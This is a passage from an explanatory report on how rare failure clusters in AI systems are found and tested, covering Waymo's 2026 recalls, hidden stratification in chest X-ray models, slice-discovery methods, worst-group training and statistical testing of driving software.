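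California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson told reporters that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo stopped using freeways elsewhere in the country soon afterwards and filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a repair.

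Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), but 11 entries are too few to show that the risk is low. Even if one entry in five ended in a collision, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing none in 11 entries. The real risk is presumably much lower because the cars are good at avoiding people and objects, and Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, doubts that the roadblock incident would have ended badly. But road workers rely on a closed lane being empty and may have their backs to it.

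### An officer hidden from view

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over how its cars behave at junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal reported that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, almost two weeks before filing.

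Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The car most likely stopped when told to, lost sight of the officer and set off again, although the published accounts don't describe the sequence in that detail.

If so, the car had recognised the officer and interpreted the gesture correctly, and the fault came afterwards. Unlike a red light, which stays on for as long as a driver has to wait, an officer's raised hand may last only a second, though the order holds until the officer changes it. Once a lorry passes between them, software that responds only to what its sensors currently detect no longer registers the order, and may drive on if the traffic light is green.

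The software therefore needs to remember the order and decide when it has lapsed. If the lorry hides the officer for five seconds, a car that remembers the order for only two seconds will pull out into crossing traffic. Remembering it for two minutes would prevent that error, but the car might then block the junction after the officer has left, possibly with an ambulance behind it. Waiting until the car can see the spot where the officer stood would avoid both problems in this example, but it would not help if the officer had walked to the other side of the junction.

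### Why an empty lane can be the problem

In the Tesla and Ford crashes, a solid object stood in the lane, and detecting it reliably would have been good reason to brake. But a closed lane is often empty, so even perfect detection of vehicles would only confirm that the road is clear, and the gap between two freeway cones is wide enough for a car.

Cones, flares and gestures matter because they override the map and the ordinary rules.

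| Scene | What the map or ordinary rules allow | What overrides them |
|---|---|---|
| Closed ramp in Phoenix | Joining the freeway | A closure sign |
| Closed lane in the Bay Area | Driving in the lane | A line of cones |
| Rolling roadblock | Overtaking a slow vehicle | A patrol car weaving across the lanes |
| Junction with an officer | Going on green | A raised hand |

Hogan makes this argument about the police, who at a roadblock impose a speed limit and a traffic pattern that no sign displays. Hogan concludes that driving is "a social behavior" as well as a matter of rules. Knutsson makes a related point about roadworks, where the car has to adjust because its map no longer matches the road. Explaining the failures by treating cones, flares and gestures as a single category is an interpretation that goes beyond both journalists' accounts and Waymo's filings.

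The interpretation fits the hand-signal collision and the roadblock well. It also fits one part of Waymo's explanation, that the software gave a line of cones too little weight. The other part, that the software failed to recognise a construction zone, could be an ordinary perception error, like failing to detect a parked car. Training would make either fault more likely, because a lane that the map shows as open is almost always open, so the software learns from common examples to rely on the map.

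If so, better sensors would help less here than they would have helped the Fords. The software also has to decide whose signals to obey, and it can err by obeying too readily. Road crews sometimes leave a cone behind, and a car that treated every cone as a closure would stop for no reason. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do when someone who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light.

### Repairing the software or avoiding the scene

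On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping on faster roads. No cones or officers were involved, so a car can detect a hazard and still respond wrongly even outside scenes that people have improvised.

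As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from such roads when flooding was likely. All 3,791 vehicles in the recall had this remedy by the evening of the same day. The new software was still in development when Waymo filed the recall in May. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA acknowledged the restriction but noted "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended report.

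The main advantage of a restriction is that it is faster than a software fix. Waymo began installing new software for roadworks four weeks after the May restriction and finished nearly six weeks after it. A company can also impose a restriction before it understands the fault. The safety committee could keep cars off freeways on 19 May without knowing whether the fault was in perception or planning.

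Restricting where the cars drive only works if the company can tell in advance where the scene will occur. A map shows every freeway, so a ban on freeways is easy to enforce and eliminates the risk of entering a closed freeway lane. Floods are harder to predict. SFist (2026) reported that, about two weeks after the flood recall, Waymo suspended a service because of flooded areas, and Developments Today's *Freeway service paused across four markets* mentions a car stuck in Atlanta that week. Officers can start directing traffic at any junction where the lights fail, so the company would have to exclude the whole city to rule that out.

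A restriction wide enough to be reliable also prevents a lot of harmless driving. If one freeway trip in 5,000 would end in a closed lane, a freeway ban cancels or diverts 4,999 safe trips to prevent that one. Diverting trips also adds risk, because city streets have more crashes per mile than freeways. Waymo could instead avoid only the closures that road authorities have announced, and the June remedy included a measure like this. That would disrupt far fewer safe trips, but a list of planned roadworks can't include a rolling roadblock or the scene of a crash that happened ten minutes ago.

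New software, if it works, keeps the service running and protects the car even in scenes nobody foresaw. But it takes time, it may introduce errors elsewhere (a car that slows down whenever it suspects roadworks will sometimes brake unnecessarily on a fast road), and it is hard to show that it works. If the old software entered one closure in 100, a fleet with a useless repair would still have about a 60% chance of encountering the next 50 closures without entering any. Waymo resumed freeway driving nine days after it began installing the June software, which left little time to test it at real closures.

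A restriction makes that proof harder to get, because cars that stay off freeways provide no evidence of how they would behave there. Simulations and closed courses can fill part of the gap, but Waymo had used both before it launched the freeway service. It could also test the new software on the road with trained drivers behind the wheel, sending them to as many closures as possible. Fifty closures without an entry would prove little, but 500 would be strong evidence, because software that entered one closure in 100 would have less than a 1% chance of staying out of all 500. Such a trial would be safer for road workers than reopening the service and waiting for reports.

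## Clusters hidden inside test data: chest X-rays and slice discovery

Crashes, citations and complaints revealed the driving clusters. In medical imaging, researchers found a dangerous cluster without waiting for patients to be harmed. The failures were already in the test data, hidden by a good average score.

The model is meant to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space around the lung. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. A model trained on images of treated patients can therefore score well by recognising the tube.

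In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist on the team reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) it had missed had no chest drain. The team then labelled each pneumothorax case in the test set by whether it had a drain, and scored the two groups separately.

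| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of positive results that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | Not given |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 60% |

AUC is the probability that the model gives a random image with the disease a higher score than a random image without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model ranked such a pair wrongly 6% of the time for patients with drains and 23% of the time for patients without. The last column is weaker evidence, because positive results are more often correct in any group where the disease is common.

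About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains. Those patients were already being treated and were usually out of danger, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can kill. The model was therefore worst at detecting the untreated cases, where a diagnosis would help most.

The three AUC figures are not quite consistent. If both groups had been compared with the same disease-free images, the overall AUC would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, so the comparison images probably differed. The pattern is still well established. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a second team that found it in this collection and another. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports that CheXNet, a well-known X-ray model, did poorly on cases without tubes and notably better on those with them.

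For *LADDER*, Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024) trained another model on the same collection. It recognised about 98% of collapsed lungs with drains and 31% of those without. If 80% of cases had drains, such a model would detect about 85% of all collapsed lungs but miss 69% of the untreated ones.

### Hidden stratification

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification, meaning that a class in the data contains unrecognised subsets on which a model may do much worse. Their other examples show that rarity is only one cause. A model for hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and detected 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of all fractures. Those percentages correspond to about a dozen missed fractures, about four of them subtle.

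In a collection of bone and joint X-rays, by contrast, one of the rarer kinds of abnormality was among the easiest to detect. Images with metal hardware made up 11% of the abnormal cases and had an AUC of 0.98, because metal is easy to see. Degenerative joint disease made up 43% and had an AUC of only 0.76. Its signs are subtle, and the training labels marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal.

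A model's poor performance on one subset can also be due to another subset that overlaps with it. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax models performed differently for men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that the difference was no longer statistically significant once drains were equally common in the data for both sexes. Collecting more X-rays of the disadvantaged sex would probably have helped little if most of them showed drains too.

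### What counts as an error slice

Researchers have since tried to automate the radiologist's discovery. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define the goal as finding a subset *S* of the data for which

average loss in *S* > average loss overall + ε

and whose members have something in common that a person can easily interpret. The margin ε sets how much worse the model has to do before the subset counts. In the example with the 31% detection rate, if a missed case has a loss of 1 and a detected case a loss of 0, the average loss is 0.69 for patients without drains and 0.15 overall. The subset therefore qualifies for any margin below 0.54. A subset that meets both conditions is an error slice, which is a failure cluster within a labelled dataset.

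The second condition makes the problem hard. Without it, a program could return the set of all the model's mistakes, which has a 100% error rate but doesn't help explain them. The search also needs labelled data that the model did not train on, because a large network fits its training data almost perfectly and makes few mistakes on it.

### How Domino searches

Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues developed, looks for error slices in three steps.

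1. **Embed.** A separate network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. That network learned from images paired with text, so an image and a phrase that describes it get similar embeddings.
2. **Slice.** A statistical model assumes that every image belongs to one of several hidden groups. Each group has its own typical embeddings, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions by the model under test. The program adjusts the groups until they fit the data as well as possible.
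3. **Describe.** The program averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. It then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the remainder. If the group consists of cars in snow, subtracting the average car should leave something close to "snow".

The second step is where errors come in. For each image and each group, the program computes

P(group) × P(embedding | group) × P(true label | group)^γ × P(prediction | group)^γ

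and it maximises the sum of the logarithms of these products, added up over the groups for each image. With γ at zero, the groups depend only on what the images look like. A higher γ pulls together images on which the model made the same kind of mistake, such as missing a collapsed lung, even if they look less alike.

The researchers tested Domino on 1,235 problems made from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a weak slice they had built in. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For rare slices in photographs, its top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% of cases, and the right name was among its top ten phrases in 57%.

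Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the slices, even though the researchers had made sure that each one existed and had a name. They warn that such tools could give developers "a false sense of security". Domino's second step also did worse than a very simple method on slices caused by a misleading correlation, such as the one involving chest drains. The simple method sorts images by true label and prediction, which puts all the missed collapsed lungs in one group.

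The choice of embedding affects which slices a program can find. A model that relies on drains has to represent them in its internal values, so those values can reveal the slice. This probably explains why Oakden-Rayner and colleagues could partly recover the drain problem with basic clustering of those values. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the cluster with few errors and in 17% of those in the cluster with many. The same clustering did not usefully separate the bone and joint cases.

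*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training teaches networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a machine took the image. If that variation still causes errors, clustering the embeddings may miss them. *CB-SLICE* (2026) objects that Domino's descriptions come from a separate network and may not reflect why the model under test fails.

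### Searching for coherence directly

Yu and colleagues added a direct measure of whether the images in a slice belong together, which Domino lacks. They call it manifold compactness. Their program links each image to its *k* nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar embeddings. A slice's compactness is the number of these neighbours that are also in the slice, averaged over the images in the slice. If *k* is 10, a random 5% of the images would score about 0.5, and a slice that contained all its members' neighbours would score 10.

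The program gives each image *i* a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights that maximise

Σ *wᵢ* × lossᵢ + λ × (weighted number of neighbour links inside the slice)

The first term favours images with large errors, and the second favours images that resemble one another. The user sets λ, which balances the two terms, and the slice's maximum size as a share of the dataset. Because the method needs only the loss on each image, it also works for object detectors, which Domino can't handle.

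Yu and colleagues tested both methods on 886 problems from Domino's benchmark, comparing the ten images that each method ranked highest in its slice. For rare slices, 61% of the new method's images belonged to the true slice, against 53% of Domino's. For correlation slices, the figures were 47% and 36%. The new method also scored higher on compactness, but this is weak evidence in its favour because the method maximises compactness.

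The researchers also tried the program on a detector they had trained on driving photographs. The detector's average precision, a standard score for detectors, was 71% for pedestrians overall and 54% in the slice that the program selected. The sample images from that slice were all taken at night. The program found this unsurprising weakness without any labels for time of day.

The size setting is a problem for rare scenes. The best solution is always as large as the setting allows, so if the user sets it at 5% of 10,000 images, the program returns 500. If 20 of those show a parked fire engine, the other 480 will probably hide the pattern. A much smaller setting would help, but the user would need to know roughly how rare the scene is.

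### When a slice misleads the person who reads it

A slice is useful only if someone draws the right conclusion from it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this with 15 computer science students and a model that detects everyday objects. Each student saw 12 sets of 20 images. Some sets came from Domino, some from another slice discovery method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. For each set, the student described a group of images on which the model did badly.

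The researchers then searched the dataset for images that matched each description and checked the matches by hand. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on that type of object. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching images to check.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
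| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong, and a company that acted on a wrong one would collect data for a weakness that didn't exist. Three students looked at each set, but all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the sets from the two discovery methods.

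The students had no reliable way to tell which of their descriptions were correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two methods.

The likely reason is that slice discovery selects images partly because the model failed on them. Suppose a dataset has 200 photographs of giraffes behind fences and the model misses the giraffe in 60 of them, or 30%, the same rate as for giraffes in general. A program that searches for errors might show 20 of these photographs, including 18 misses. A viewer would conclude that fences cause the misses, because the program showed only 2 of the 140 photographs in which the model detected the giraffe. Crash files are biased in the same way, since they omit the fire engines that cars passed safely.

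Searching through many possible slices adds another risk, which is that some will look bad by luck. Suppose a program describes each test question by 20 yes-or-no properties and tries every combination of three. That makes 9,120 possible slices, and if each has a 1% chance of looking bad by luck, about 91 will. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which audits language models, gives an example of a slice defined by three such properties with a 93% error rate. It treats such results as candidates that still need separate confirmation.

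### Checking a hypothesis

To confirm that fences are a problem, a developer needs all the images of fenced giraffes, or a fair sample of them, including the ones the model got right. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) automated this step for text with a tool called SemSlicer. The user names a trait, such as "Muslim" for a model that detects toxic comments. A language model turns the trait into a yes-or-no question and labels a few examples. A cheaper language model then answers the question for every comment in the dataset, and the user compares the toxicity model's accuracy on the "yes" comments with its overall accuracy.

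A keyword search would miss too many relevant examples. In a set of hotel reviews, the word "location" appeared in only 6% of the reviews that discussed location, and a carefully extended list of phrases found only 65% of them. For a dataset of 6,000 comments, SemSlicer cost between $0.26 and $9.56 per slice, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators.

The researchers tested SemSlicer on 26 slices that already had labels. The models did significantly worse than average on seven of them. SemSlicer identified all seven and raised one false alarm, although its slices were far from perfect. Wrongly included comments shrink the measured gap but don't necessarily hide it. If a model is 50% accurate on a slice and 70% accurate elsewhere, and 30% of the selected comments don't belong in the slice, the measured accuracy is 56%, still clearly below 70%.

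Dilution is much worse when the trait is very rare. Suppose ten items in a million show the scene and the language model wrongly answers "yes" for 1% of the rest. The slice will then contain about 10,000 wrong items and at most ten right ones, so the tested model's accuracy on the slice will look normal even if it fails on all ten. The smallest slices in the researchers' test made up 0.5% of the data, 500 times the share in this example. For rarer scenes, a person would have to check the selected items.

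### Repairing a known slice

Once developers have confirmed a slice, they can collect more examples of it, such as X-rays of patients with untreated collapsed lungs. They can also give the existing examples more weight in training. *Distributionally robust self-supervised learning for tabular data* (Ghosh, Xie and Kuznetsov, 2024) describes one method, Just Train Twice, which trains a model, finds the examples it gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on those. This doesn't require anyone to name the slice, but it also gives more weight to examples that count as errors only because they are mislabeled.

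A third approach is to train for the worst group. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which a rare group hardly counts. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead minimise

max over groups *g* of (average loss in group *g*)

so that the model improves by this measure only when its worst group does. They tested the method on photographs of celebrities, in which a model had to tell whether a person had blond hair. Most blond people in the collection are women, and blond men make up only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, or 0.9%.

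| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Worst-group | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Worst-group, stopped early | 91.8% | 88.3% |

Worst-group training did not help at first, because a large network can memorise nearly every training image, including those of blond men. The loss was then close to zero in all groups, so there was no worst group to improve. Stopping training early prevented memorisation, and accuracy in the worst group more than doubled.

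Average accuracy fell by three percentage points as a result. In 10,000 photographs with the same mix of people, mistakes would rise from 520 to 820. If blond men are the worst group, they would account for about 85 of the photographs, and mistakes on them would fall from 50 to 10. The model would therefore make eight or nine extra mistakes on other people for each one it avoided on a blond man. That is a poor trade-off for classifying hair colour, but it could be a good one for detecting a disease that is fatal if a doctor misses it.

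Ghosh and colleagues tested several repairs to the pneumothorax model on patients without chest drains. Ordinary training scored 60.3, worst-group training 71.1 and their method 76.2, on a different scale from the 31% above. Their method gives a language model sentences from radiology reports that match the images the classifier gets right, and asks it what the classifier may be relying on. The method identified chest drains without a label for them, then retrained the network's last layer on balanced data for each suspected shortcut.

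These repairs reduced the problem but did not solve it, and Ghosh and colleagues note that methods aimed at the worst group can increase errors in other groups. Worst-group training also requires a group label for every training image, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that medical datasets often lack the information needed to define the groups.

### Slice discovery for language and driving models

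Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) extended these methods beyond simple image classification in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*. They looked for groups of toxic comments that a language model misjudges, such as those about a particular demographic group. Their program asks a person whether a comment belongs to a slice, mostly choosing the comments it is least sure about. On several slices, it got competitive results with 2 to 10% of the available answers. The person still has to recognise the pattern, but has far fewer comments to read.

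Driving needs methods that examine individual objects, because a detector may miss only one of 20 cars in a street scene. *GH-ESD* (2025) describes a method that generates possible causes of failure, then uses a vision-language model to find the image regions where they apply. The paper also provides a set of real detector failures that experts have grouped into slices, so researchers can test such methods on errors that were not introduced artificially.

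In *VISLIX* (2025), experts used slice discovery to write a validation report on a car detector. The program found 13 slices. One contained mainly errors at airports, and two others mostly showed commercial scenes such as exhibitions, typically with the cars' bonnets open. The slice with the most missed cars showed streets where cars overlapped, and the likely cause was poor labelling. These patterns are real, but failing to detect a car with its bonnet open at an exhibition is unlikely to kill anyone, and ranking slices by errors does not account for how much harm an error would do.

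To complement slice discovery, *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) therefore proposes that developers list the slices that matter for safety beforehand and spend a limited testing budget on those first. A stopped fire engine would be near the top of the list even if the detector rarely failed on it. This approach depends on people thinking of the right scenes, whereas slice discovery can find some that nobody listed.

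### Scenes that are not in the data

No method of this kind can discover a scene that is missing from the labelled data. Yu and colleagues used a collection of 79,863 driving images and set aside a quarter of them, about 20,000, for the search. If a parked fire engine appears in one image in 100,000, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20,000 shows one. Finding 50 examples, to form a recognisable group, would require about five million labelled images.

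Unlabelled video doesn't fill the gap, because the program needs labels to compute a loss. Wrong labels can also hide a slice. If annotators overlooked the same fire engine that the detector missed, the miss counts as correct.

Testers can get around the limits of a fixed dataset by generating new test cases. *FailureAtlas* (2025) does this for programs that create images from text, by combining objects and attributes into prompts and checking the resulting pictures. It explored 439,467 combinations for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, and found 247,430 that failed. The search can reach combinations that no dataset contains, but only if the objects and attributes are on its list of concepts. Prompts are also easy to write, whereas testing a driving system requires realistic sensor data for every scene.

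## Why tests before release miss these scenes

A company can test a driving system on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulation before releasing it. Road tests miss rare failures because they cover too few miles. On tracks and in simulation, testers can repeat a rare scene as often as they like, but someone has to think of the scene first.

### How many miles it takes

If a system fails in each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in *n* trials is

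(1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the chance of seeing none in n trials, (1 − p)^n, has to fall to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n ≈ 3/p. Statisticians also use this result in reverse, as the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. A car that has handled 300 stopped school buses without a mistake could still fail at one in 100.

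If a car encounters a fire engine blocking its lane once per million miles and fails to stop one time in twenty, it fails once per 20 million miles. The last column of the table assumes a fleet that drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in October 2025, according to NHTSA.

| Miles driven | Chance of at least one failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5% | Half a week |
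| 10 million | 39% | 5 weeks |
| 20 million | 63% | 10 weeks |
| 60 million | 95% | 30 weeks |

In a million-mile test, there is a 37% chance that the cars never meet the scene and a 58% chance that they meet it and handle it correctly every time, which would reassure the testers. Twenty test cars that each covered 1,000 miles a week would need about 58 years to drive 60 million miles. The released fleet would have a failure about every ten weeks.

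The best-known estimates for road testing use the same arithmetic. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. *Certified Control* (2021) cites an estimate that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they do better. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses a target of half the human rate and doubles the result as a precaution, to get 844 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, concluded that "test-driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence" of safety.

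Testers who have good reason to trust a system beforehand can test it over fewer miles. In one example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a method that takes this prior confidence into account cuts the requirement from 275 million miles to 69 million, provided there are no deaths during the test. In another example, with 43 deaths, the same method needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives.

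Even 275 million miles of test driving would not reliably show how a car behaves in one rare class of scene. If such scenes occur once per 100 million miles and the car fails in half of them, the test has a 25% chance of recording no failures in them.

These calculations also assume that the car doesn't change during testing. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that the usual models assume a constant failure rate and independent events, and that software updates and changing surroundings can break both assumptions. *Certified Control* considers the mileage evidence invalid as soon as the code changes. That is too strict if an update alters only the map display, but it fits the Waymo release that changed how the cars behaved around school buses. A company that updates its software every few weeks never finishes a 60-million-mile test of any one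 version.

### What a catalogue of scenes leaves out

Testers who already suspect that the fire engine scene causes failures can stage it. If the system fails in one of every twenty encounters, about 60 staged encounters give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the same chance as 60 million miles of ordinary driving. This is the appeal of scenario testing, in which a company works through a catalogue of difficult scenes.

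The main standard for the purpose is ISO 21448, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers functional insufficiencies, including those of machine learning, and distinguishes two sources:

- An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the designers asked for. Waymo's decision to rank clearing the way above waiting for a school bus would probably count.
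- A performance insufficiency is a technical limit. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives the example of an obstacle detector that misses too many obstacles.

An insufficiency causes harm only when a condition in the scene, which ISO calls a triggering condition, activates it. In the two fatal Ford crashes, these conditions probably included darkness, high speed and a car that had stopped before the sensors first detected it. ISO's standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as an inattentive Level 2 driver, and assistance by a remote user, which would include the wrong answer from Waymo's assistant in Michigan.

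According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), analysts start with the conditions the system is meant to operate in, look for triggering conditions there, and turn these into scenarios and then concrete tests. Each scenario falls into one of four areas. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) summarises these areas and the duties attached to them.

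| | Known scenarios | Unknown scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Confirm that the risk is acceptable | No specific duty |
| Hazardous | Evaluate the risk of each one and change the system until it is acceptable | Show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough |

A catalogue can cover only known scenarios. For unknown hazardous ones, the ISO standard relies on statistics, which again require a very large number of test miles. The standard also allows testers to search for unknown scenarios by varying the parameters of known ones, systematically or at random. Varying the position of a parked fire engine and the speed of the approaching car may uncover a dangerous combination, but it won't add a police officer to the scene unless someone has included officers as a parameter.

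Analysts must also account for triggering conditions that tend to occur together with dangerous scenes. Suppose a car meets a blocked lane once per million miles and dense fog in one mile of every thousand. If the two were independent, the car would meet a blocked lane in fog once per billion miles, and a company might reasonably ignore the combination. But if fog makes blocked lanes 50 times as likely, the car would meet both together once per 20 million miles.

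Reichenbächer and his co-authors, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, argue that only customers' cars can supply representative data of this kind. But the standard asks developers for the information before release. Cars already on the road can supply it for the next model, which helps an established carmaker more than a company launching its first robotaxi.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, criticise the standard for assuming that developers can write complete enough specifications before deployment. They list robotaxi incidents that would have been hard for anyone to imagine beforehand. One car following an articulated bus tracked the front half, ignored the back half and crashed into the back half. Others dragged downed power lines and emergency tape along a street. A group of cars became stranded when a concert elsewhere overloaded the mobile phone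 network.

### Searching for rare failures faster

Importance sampling makes dangerous scenes common in the test and then corrects for having done so. Let *x* stand for everything that happens in one test drive, P(x) for its probability in real traffic and q(x) for its probability in the test. The testers run *n* drives and estimate the crash probability as

(1/n) × Σ P(crash | xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

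The fraction at the end is a weight, which shrinks the contribution of any scene that the test contains too often.

In the fire engine example, each mile counts as one drive. The scene occurs in one real mile per million, but the testers put it in half of their miles, so each failure has a weight of 0.000001 / 0.5, or 0.000002. In 1,000 test miles, the car would meet the fire engine about 500 times and fail about 25 times. The estimated failure rate is then 25 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or one failure per 20 million miles. A thousand test miles are enough to estimate this rate because about half of them include the fire engine.

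The estimate is correct on average only if q(x) is above zero wherever a crash is possible. If the test never includes fire engines, the estimate omits crashes involving them, and the testers can't tell this from the result. The testers also need to know P(x), the natural frequency of each scene. If they think a scene is ten times rarer than it is, their estimate for it will be ten times too low.

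Adversarial scenario generation searches for failures without applying the correction. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to control the eight vehicles nearest to a simulated self-driving car. Every tenth of a second, each vehicle could change lanes or choose one of 31 rates of braking and acceleration. The network received 20 points for a crash and none otherwise. In one case, three vehicles boxed the car in until it crashed. Such a search shows that a failure is possible, but not that it is likely, because real drivers seldom cooperate to cause a collision.

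The network learned this only with dense reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward. Crashes were so rare that the ordinary version learned nothing useful. The dense version kept only the critical moments, as Liu and Feng propose, and linked them together, which removed 99.3% of the time steps.

The researchers then combined the method with importance sampling. Nearly all the surrounding vehicles behave as recorded drivers do, but at selected moments the most critical one makes a dangerous manoeuvre, with a probability the network has learned. In one simulated motorway, crashes became about 20,000 times as frequent. After weighting, the estimated crash rate matched that of ordinary simulated traffic.

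| Setting | Tests needed in ordinary traffic | Tests needed with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

The figures are the numbers of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. The real car, a Lincoln running open-source driving software, drove among virtual vehicles. The speed-up ranges from about a thousand to more than a hundred thousand times, which could reduce years of testing to days.

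Feng and colleagues' work applies only to crashes that their test environment can produce. They modelled moving vehicles and the shape of the road. They left out weather, temporary changes to the road and several other layers of a full driving environment, though they expect others could add them. The virtual cars' manoeuvres therefore cannot create a line of cones, a flashing light bar or an officer's raised hand. The three approaches rest on different assumptions about which scenes are possible.

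| Method | Result | Assumption about possible scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | An estimated failure rate | The test includes every scene that can cause a failure, and the testers know how common each one is |
| Adversarial generation | Examples of failures, but no rate | Every failure that matters can arise from the moves that the program controls |
| Dense reinforcement learning with importance sampling | An estimated failure rate from far fewer tests | As for importance sampling, and the program never discards a moment that could lead to a crash |

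For language models, researchers have tried to forecast rare failures from the most extreme results of a smaller test, as a later section describes.

### Collections of rare scenes

Companies can also collect rare scenes from real driving and reuse them. WOD-E2E, a collection that Xu and colleagues released in October 2025, contains 4,021 segments of about 20 seconds each, filmed by eight cameras. It has eleven categories, including "Spotlight", a hand-picked group of hard cases.

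Software can't drive through a recording, so the test scores the path it plans for the five seconds after a critical moment. Human raters have already scored three paths from that moment. Each path started with 10 points and usually lost two for every problem of safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. If the system's plan closely follows one of these paths, it receives that path's rating. At higher speeds, "closely" means within 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthwise after five seconds. Beyond that, the score falls steeply towards a minimum of 4.

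Poutine had the highest average, 7.986, of the systems that Xu and colleagues described in detail. RAP reached 8.043, and *DriveMA* (2026) reached 8.079 by May 2026. The highest published result is 8.135, from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), which adjusts how strongly a driving model's written reasoning influences its plan. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 8.110 in November, using a small network that analyzes the image along each candidate path.

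The averages hide differences between types of scene. The smaller DriveMA model scored 8.060 overall but 7.251 on the Spotlight cases. GGDriver scored 8.768 in construction zones and 7.854 around cyclists. Sun and colleagues list only four of the eleven categories, leaving out the one with emergency vehicles.

Because no plan can score below 4, a system can also fail often and still have a high average. A system that scored 9 in 90% of scenes and 4 in the rest would average 8.5, higher than any published system, even though its plans in 10% of scenes were far from any acceptable plan.

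The collection is small for its purpose, with 1,505 test segments, or about 137 per category. By the rule of three, a system with no failures in a typical category could still have a failure rate of 2%. Categories also mix several scene classes. "Special vehicles" includes both emergency vehicles that block the road and those a driver must pull over for, which call for opposite responses.

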